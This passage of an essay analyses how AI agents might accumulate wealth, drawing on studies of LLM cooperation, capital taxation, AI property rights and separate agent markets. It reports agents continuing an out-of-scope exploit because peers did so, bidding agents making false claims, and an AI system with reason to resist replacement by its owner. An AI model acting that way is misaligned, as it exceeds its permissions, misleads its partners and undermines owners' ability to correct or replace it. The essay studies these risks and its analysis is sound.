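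Chassang regards visible constitutions as the model's main strong assumption. Anthropic publishes much of the constitution it writes for Claude, but outsiders can't easily check that the document governs each decision, and proving that it does might expose trade secrets. The simulated enforcers checked what a partner had promised to give, not what it gave, so an agent that promised enough but gave nothing would have passed. If the norm is to give half, enforcers have to catch more than half of such impostors. The bidding agents that Ying and colleagues studied made false claims in most of their sessions. Chassang suggests that enforcers could look at a partner's past gifts instead, which would require a trustworthy record of them.

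The game also pairs farms at random, so a rare selfish agent nearly always meets an enforcer. Real agents can search for partners, and if a selfish barley farm and a selfish hops farm find each other online, they can trade every round and grow twice as fast as the enforcers around them. The results of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* suggest that such connections matter. Cooperation lasted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents playing a two-player game, but its stability depended heavily on which agents were linked.

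A boycott has no effect on an agent that needs no partner. Chassang concedes that agents can't discipline one another once production is concentrated and integrated. A boycott also gives a rich selfish agent a good reason to buy its own hops farm. Boycotts therefore work best before any agent has accumulated much.

Every simulated run also began with only sharers. If a developer released norm enforcers into a selfish market and they held 10% of farms, their fitness would be 0.05, compared with 0.9 for the selfish agents. Pragmatic enforcers could enter such a market without a disadvantage, but they would give people nothing until they held most of it.

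Chassang set the death and mutation rates high so that the simulations would run with less computation, so a hundred rounds don't correspond to any number of years. The high mutation rate probably makes enforcement look weaker than it would be among agents whose instructions seldom change, because it breaks the condition under which the recursive rule is stable.

The Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of how agents influence each other without a market. Chassang notes that the agents don't appear to have copied themselves in full. Instead, methods and aims spread through a shared message board. One agent recognised that an exploit was out of scope but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another read about the same kind of activity, judged it unethical and declined to join. An agent that declines avoids wrongdoing itself, but it doesn't stop the others unless they need its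 help.

Chassang also proposes training agents to recognise misconduct in others, keep the evidence and report it to humans or other agents. This would work only if someone could act on the reports, so it depends on people still having some control. Its advantage is that one honest agent can do it without a majority.

### Cooperation among language models under selection

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donation game in which the richer half of each generation advises the next. The outcome depended on the starting point, as it does for norm enforcers. Among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish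 one.

Cooperation also depended on what agents could see. Pairs never met twice, so donors relied on a record of what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. When the record covered only one step, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and disappeared among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The longer record may help because a refusal to give looks selfish unless the observer knows whom the agent refused. Agents that enforce sharing can likewise look selfish if others judge them by their actions alone.

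In another version, agents could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of someone else's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and ended up poorer. Agents can also choose punishments that are too weak. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round when the experimenters let the model set the size of the penalty.

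Agents can also punish the enforcers. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish others for failing to punish cheats. When prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who punished cheats. A majority of selfish agents could similarly refuse to trade with sharers, since boycotts support whatever norm the majority holds.

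Cooperation among newer models holds up well when conditions are favourable. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Populations of twelve agents then evolved by the same kind of one-at-a-time replacement that Chassang analysed. When aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents started in equal numbers, aggressive ones took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected from chance. When aggressive agents started with eight of the twelve places and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected from chance. Together, an aggressive majority and frequent errors removed most of the advantage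 of cooperating, and a real market for AI services could easily have both.

Sharing can also survive without enforcers if everyone suffers when it stops. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players pay into a pool over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the pool misses its target. The researchers used the payoffs from games played by five models to calculate which model would spread if agents copied high earners. In a population of six, the model that spread most was Qwen3-235B, which paid in the least. With the risk of loss at 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, the model that spread most at moderate and high risk was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its fair share.

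Most of this evidence is more favourable to sharing than Chassang's game, because donations and contributions stay among the agents and make a population of cooperators richer. Huynh and colleagues mention a study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts stayed prosocial when selection acted on whole groups but collapsed into defection when it acted on individuals. But selection between groups wouldn't protect gifts to people, because the groups that gave most would grow most slowly.

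The pool game comes closer to giving something away for no return when the risk of loss is zero. Paying in then helped nobody, yet four of the five models still gave up between 18 and 37 of their 40 units on average. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.0 to 4.8, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed. Neutral wording alone had made little difference. An owner who wanted an agent to keep more could get much the same result by adding a sentence to its prompt, and anyone who copied that agent would copy the sentence too.

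## What competition and ownership do to accumulation

A competitor can hold another agent back without the majority that enforcers need. If one shop agent makes unusually high profits from candles, rivals can sell candles too, until candles are no more profitable than anything else. Economists call this *free entry*, and for many of them it would be the first objection to the idea that some agents could keep outgrowing the rest.

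### What free entry limits

Free entry usually eliminates the extra profit that comes from a discovery. An agent that finds a cheap supplier might earn 18% on its holdings while others earn 10%, but only until the others find the same supplier. The ordinary 10% return remains because investors move their money out of businesses that return less than other investments would.

Competition doesn't help the agents that pay people the most. They need unusually high returns to grow as fast as agents that save more, and rivals compete those returns away. Once all agents earn the same return, they differ mainly in how much of it they keep. Entrants also copy the agent they compete with, so they reduce its profit but make agents like it more common.

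Entry can still hold down the income of agents as a group. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses a desert to explain when. To put numbers on the example, suppose ten people each own one oasis and earn $100 a day from water, and a 1% rise in supply lowers the price by about 2%. An owner who digs a second oasis then earns $165, while the other nine each drop to $83. If all ten dig, the price falls by three quarters, so each owner earns $50 from twice as much water and everyone else in the desert benefits from the lower price.

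Trammell and Patel think machines have been in this position for centuries, because each extra machine needed workers to run it. As machines multiplied, the returns on them fell and wages rose. They therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. But they expect him to be right after *full automation*, when capital is abundant and machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Extra machines would then stay useful. If a 1% rise in the supply of water lowered its price by only half a percent, the ten owners would earn $141 each after they all dug, so accumulation would enrich the whole group.

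In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), Brian Albrecht doubts that returns can stay high enough for capital to keep accumulating indefinitely. He points out that savers want 3 to 5% a year for waiting, and that fast progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, new capital has to produce at least 33% of its value a year to be worth adding, however much capital already exists. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with 70 or 80% of income going to capital.

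Falling returns are a good reason to doubt forecasts in which capital takes everything. They limit the total amount of capital, but they don't stop selection among agents from changing who holds it. In Becker's model, returns fall until accumulation stops, and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. AI agents might push returns lower than human savers would, because a person stops saving when the return is too small, while an agent instructed to reinvest 90% of its earnings will do so even at a return of 1%.

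Entry may not be equally free for everyone, either. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. According to Trammell and Patel, firms that outsiders can't buy shares in held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI agents could widen such gaps, because richer users can afford more capable assistants, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

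### Cowen's request for a model

Arguments like these are hard to settle in words, as Tyler Cowen said of Hendrycks's paper in the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked for a formal model in which people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The model should also let people offer AIs the kinds of contracts that employers use when they can't watch their workers.

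Several models have appeared since. Ely and Szentes's model has markets and prices but no such contracts. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* has something like the first feature, because people restore the systems that help them. None of the models described so far has both features, so they only partly meet Cowen's challenge.

The contracts he had in mind have an awkward consequence, which is that they would require the agent to accumulate resources. He suggested that if AIs are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about average results, people might get the best possible work from them. The standard way to achieve this is for the owner to take a fixed fee and let the agent keep the rest. Suppose a shop is equally likely to earn $60,000 or $20,000 in a year. If the owner charges the agent $38,000 a year, the agent gains $2,000 on average and has every reason to work hard,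 because it keeps each extra dollar. In a bad year, though, it owes $18,000 more than the shop earned. To cover that, it needs savings and the right to own them.

### Directing assets and owning them

At present an agent can't sign such a contract, because its earnings legally belong to someone else. An owner can sell an asset, give it away, borrow against it and keep it after changing jobs, while someone who only directs the asset can do what the owner allows, for as long as the owner allows it. A pension fund manager, for example, may direct $10 billion and own none of it. Similarly, when the investor dismisses one of her shop agents, she keeps the cash and the candles.

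Agents' gains therefore legally belong to their owners. This is partly reassuring, because if the investor's agents retain 60% of their earnings, her wealth grows and she can decide to spend it. But ownership doesn't prevent accumulating agents from becoming common, since owners who want to get richer will copy them, and it doesn't protect people who own nothing.

Ownership also gives less control when several steps separate the owner from the money. A company owns its cash, so a shareholder can't withdraw her portion. The directors decide on dividends, and if they follow an agent's advice every quarter, the agent effectively decides how much profit the company keeps. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) discusses a man who might want an AI to manage his intellectual property or run his nonprofit. It warns that the line between managing property for another and holding it for oneself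 "can dissolve quickly in practice".

The line becomes even less clear when an owner dies. Trammell and Patel note that families already use trusts to leave wealth to descendants who have no right to spend it quickly, and that AI agents may be easier than people to bind to a policy. A rule-abiding agent might then reinvest nearly all of a fortune, as a grandparent had ordered, while the heir who owned it on paper saw little of it.

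### Should AI systems own property?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, in order to prevent violence. The proposal covers systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue long-term goals of their own.

Their argument starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its company's property. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike first. Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off doesn't help much either, since people can't prove that they will keep that promise as AI becomes more powerful.

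Trade can make peace worth more than a surprise attack. Suppose each side gets 3 from mutual peace, 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 1 if both attack, and 0 if only the other side attacks. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If contracts add gains from trade worth 4 to each side while both stay peaceful, peace is worth 7 and a surprise attack is still worth only 5. Salib and Goldstein imagine people giving an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, along with many billions of smaller bargains. The two sides could not enforce a contract against war itself, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

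With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein see rights as a foundation for legal duties, not as a cure-all. Those duties would have more influence on a system that had something to lose.

However, property rights would also make it easier for AI agents to accumulate wealth lawfully. An agent would keep its savings when its operator dismissed it, and no owner could demand a payout. One of Korinek's exceptions, in which people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep, would no longer apply. People and AI systems could both gain from every trade, yet whichever side saved more could come to hold nearly all the wealth. A law that grants AI systems property rights would therefore need to tax their property from the start, before they had much wealth to defend.

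Lawmakers have shown little interest in giving AI legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for AI, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that more recent official documents warn against treating AI as human. A 2021 survey of American court decisions found little support among judges for extending legal personality. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises the view of the legal scholar Baeyaert, who would allow limited recognition in particular fields and leave final liability with people.

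Pressure for change may come from agents that have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and so outlives the person who built it. The paper proposes making such an agent a limited kind of legal person so that others could hold it to account for the damage it does. The idea comes from maritime law, under which a court can proceed against a ship itself. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) goes further and argues that ownership makes no sense for a system that sets its own goals and rewrites itself.

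*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes the opposite treatment. Every agent would need a registered legal person behind it, and an agent that acted on its own behalf could not register. An agent that lost its owner would keep its authority until its credentials expired, and then every registered system would turn it away. This would work like the enforcers' boycott, but it would be backed by law and wouldn't depend on how many agents chose to join. The proposal would also keep every gain attached to a person or a company.

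For now, an ownerless agent would have trouble starting a business. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) finds that under existing rules such an agent can't set up a corporation without legal persons to manage it, though it might in theory be able to form a limited liability company. The agent's former owner could also claim the profits if they depended on the owner's patents. Agents that accumulate resources in the near future will therefore almost certainly do so on someone's behalf.

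### Agents that accumulate for people

If agents work for somebody, accumulation may be what that person wants. Take the two agents that each earn 10% a period, one retaining 90% and the other 50%, and start them with equal holdings. The saver pays its owner 1% of its holdings each period and the spender pays 5%. Because the saver grows by 9% and the spender by 5%, the saver's payment overtakes the spender's when

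0.01 × 1.09^t = 0.05 × 1.05^t

This happens after ln 5 / ln(1.09/1.05), or about 43 periods. By about period 58, the saver has also paid out more in total. At a discount rate of exactly 10%, the two streams of payments are worth the same today. A more patient owner, with a lower rate, should prefer the saver.

The owner benefits only if the agent eventually pays. A change of model, a sale of the business or a careless edit to the prompt could remove the instruction to pay. If the chance of removal were 2% a period, the instruction would have only a 42% chance of lasting 43 periods. An agent that retained 99% would take about 86 periods to overtake the spender's payment, and one that retained everything would never overtake it.

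Loyal savers could also protect people against agents that accumulate for other ends. Suppose that people's agents hold 99% of an economy's wealth and an agent with goals of its own holds 1%. As long as people's agents invest the same way as the other agent, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and the shares stay the same. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), generalized this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that for any strategy an AI with other goals could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much. The influence must be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

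Christiano wanted to use the assumption in another argument, but his post also describes ways it can fail. Some people care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they will save less and end up with a smaller share. He regards this as a one-time loss at the outset. But the loss may keep growing, as in the example of the saver and the spender, where a lasting difference in how much each keeps widens the gap every period. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an AI that isn't loyal to them because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

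Wei Dai argued in a comment on the post that an obedient agent is at a disadvantage because it respects its user's wishes even when they are mistakes, while an agent with no user doesn't have to. Dai added that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that he didn't mean obedience to narrow requests, such as an order to start a car company. The user's wish would be closer to getting richer without losing control of the business or its earnings. This answers Dai if the user wants that. A pensioner who asks for her money every month wants something else, so an agent that obeys her will fall behind.

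### Values that slow an agent down

In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things people value. A parent who hires a security guard doesn't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves the parent's love for the children. Similarly, people could stop being useful workers and still have AI labour directed toward what they care about. Carlsmith asks whether their values would survive competition even then.

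He distinguishes two dangers. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race. The owners of ten shops might each reinvest nearly everything because the others do, though they would all rather reinvest less and take longer holidays. They could fix this by agreeing to pay out more, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement.

Agreement doesn't help against the second danger, which comes from competitors that want growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls them "locusts" and imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which no one with a use for the galaxy would do. In the shop example, the locust is an agent that retains all its earnings and never intends to pay anyone. It grows by 10% a period, so it gains even on the agent that retains 90%, though it needs about 76 periods to become twice that agent's size. It has no reason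 to accept a truce, because it doesn't want the holidays.

Carlsmith lists other handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have to protect frail human bodies, or may stop to think about harm that others ignore. They may also spend resources to keep their values from drifting. If every agent obeys the law, refusing to steal is no disadvantage. But supporting people still uses resources, however scrupulous the competitors are, and this has the same effect as a lower retention rate.

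His usual remedy is to prevent locusts from arising, or from growing large enough to matter. This frightens him too, because whoever has the power to do it could become a tyrant or stop the world from changing. Still, he concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition. For agents that run businesses, the limits can be milder than he fears. If a government can tax an agent's holdings or require the agent to pay some of them out, it doesn't have to inspect the agent's values.

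### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They say income would then depend on wealth, which is already far more unequal than income. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Those who saved most would pull further ahead, because falling returns and rising wages would no longer narrow the gap.

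A flat tax on earnings would slow this but not stop it. With a 30% tax, both agents in the earlier example earn 7% after tax. The saver then grows by 6.3% and the spender by 3.5%, so the saver's lead still grows. To keep the ratio of their holdings constant, the government would have to take about 2.6% of the saver's holdings each period on top of whatever it took from the spender. The tax therefore has to rise with wealth. It also has to count all of an owner's agents together, or the owner could divide the money among small ones.

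A proportional tax on profits doesn't change which agents a firm prefers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows this for the decision to automate. A firm that keeps a fraction 1 − t of its profit maximises (1 − t) × profit, which is largest when profit is largest, so the tax doesn't change the rate of automation. For the same reason, a marketing manager who copies the most profitable agent will copy the same one with or without the tax. A charge on each robot or each token of AI output works differently because it raises the cost of using the agent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reviews such charges alongside broader taxes on capital.

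Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. His argument has three steps.

1. Savers need a certain return after tax, say 4%, and spend their money instead if they can't get it.
2. With a 20% tax on capital income, capital must earn 5% before tax to leave them with 4%. It earns more only when there is less of it, so the stock of capital shrinks.
3. Workers with less equipment produce less, and their wages fall.

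The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the capital stock. So the conditions that make inequality explosive also make the tax more harmful. A worldwide agreement wouldn't solve this, because people could still save less even if they had nowhere to move their money.

Wages seem to depend heavily on how freely capital can expand. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises wages by 2.8% if firms can rent all the capital they want, and lowers them by 9 to 10% if the stock of capital is fixed. The comparison shows how much workers could lose if a tax kept capital from growing, although the fixed stock doesn't itself represent a tax.

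The two sides are partly talking about different times. Albrecht is thinking of the decades when people still earn wages, and his objection is strong there. Trammell and Patel are thinking of a later economy where most income comes from capital, so people have little wage income left to lose. They accept that the tax would slow growth, but want it anyway because they see no other way to limit inequality. A government that expects to need the tax later has a reason to introduce it now at a low rate, with the necessary records and legal powers, before there are very rich owners who could lobby against it.

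In Albrecht's model, savers are also people who save less when the return falls. An agent with a fixed instruction to retain 90% of its earnings would keep saving at that rate, so a tax on its holdings would reduce saving by less than his model predicts, unless the owner changes the instruction.

### Capital that moves abroad

A single country has a harder time taxing capital, because investors can put their next investment somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, who sends all new investment to the second when the first raises its tax. At a return of 5%, the second country has twice as much of her capital as the first after around a decade. At a return of 100%, which they consider possible in an automated economy, this takes a year at most.

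Automation also removes some of the reasons capital stays at home. A factory today needs skilled workers nearby, but a fully automated one could stand in an empty desert, in international waters or in space. Tax havens have had small economies because their populations are small, so larger countries have been able to punish them. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A haven full of robot factories would not need a large population to grow, so its economy might outgrow those of the countries that wanted to punish it.

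Agents that work online can already serve customers in countries where their owners pay no tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the ordinary return on robots from the profit that foreign owners of AI earn on their intellectual property. A country that owns the AI can tax that profit through progressive and wealth taxes, but a country that imports the AI can't reach it with a wealth tax on residents, because the owners live elsewhere. Ownership of the importing country's capital also gradually passes abroad.

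Governments can tax land and other natural resources without driving them away, but by Trammell and Patel's estimate these bring in only about 5% of world income, which is too little to offset the rest. An inheritance tax would discourage saving less than most other taxes, since people care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves. But it would miss money held by companies and some trusts, which don't die, and the agents directing that money can go on for as long as someone keeps replacing the model.

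### Spending rules, caps and antitrust

Instead of collecting the money, a government could require owners to spend it. American foundations must typically spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest a similar minimum for individuals. In the example with a 10% return, spending 5% of holdings each year would cut the saver's growth to 5%, the same as the spender's.

The minimum would have to rise with returns, however. If both agents earned 50%, the saver would already pay out 5% of its holdings under its usual instruction and would still grow by 45%, while the spender would grow by 25%. Setting the minimum as a share of *earnings* would avoid this problem. Under either rule, officials would have to decide what counts as spending, since an owner could count research that made next year's agents more profitable.

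Competition law limits accumulation less than its reputation suggests. American antitrust law forbids price fixing and mergers that harm competition, but it generally allows a firm to grow large by selling better products, which is how a rule-abiding accumulator grows. Courts and regulators also look at the market shares of individual firms, so a thousand small companies could all run copies of one agent without any of them appearing dominant. According to Trammell and Patel, Nick Bostrom has proposed merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. More people could then share in the profits, but very few firms would make the decisions.

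Limiting an agent's authority is sometimes simpler than limiting its wealth. *Toward Web 4.0* considers online organisations whose members vote on how to use shared funds, and includes a rule that AI agents may never hold more than a set fraction of the votes. With a cap of 20%, an agent could keep earning but could not outvote the human members. The rule only covers decisions made by vote, and most decisions that owners hand to agents are not made that way.

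### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, would rather design the market where agents trade than correct its results later. They call such a market a *sandbox economy* and use *permeability* to mean how much it and the human economy can affect each other. Agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash among fast-trading agents would then be less likely to wipe out people's savings.

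Inside the sandbox, each user could receive the same amount of currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked how people with different tastes could divide resources fairly. Agents would bid on their users' behalf for things such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue. The result passes Dworkin's *envy test* if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Users would have to prove that each account belonged to a different human being, or one person could collect thousands of shares.

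Equal starting amounts wouldn't keep holdings equal. The saver and the spender also started with the same amount, and after 43 periods the saver held five times as much. Tomašev and colleagues also expect more capable agents to bid better, and they mention issuing fresh credits from time to time. Fresh credits would help agents that have fallen behind without reducing what the others have accumulated. Credits that expire would be safer in a market meant to prevent accumulation, because agents couldn't carry them over and compound them. But expiring credits would also make it impossible to save for a large purchase, which some users would reasonably want to do.

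The separation may be difficult to maintain. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. But every exchange point lets a rich user turn dollars into extra bids. No single firm or country controls how permeable the whole system is, and each can attract business by making exchange a little easier than its neighbours do, which is the same competition that makes capital hard to tax.
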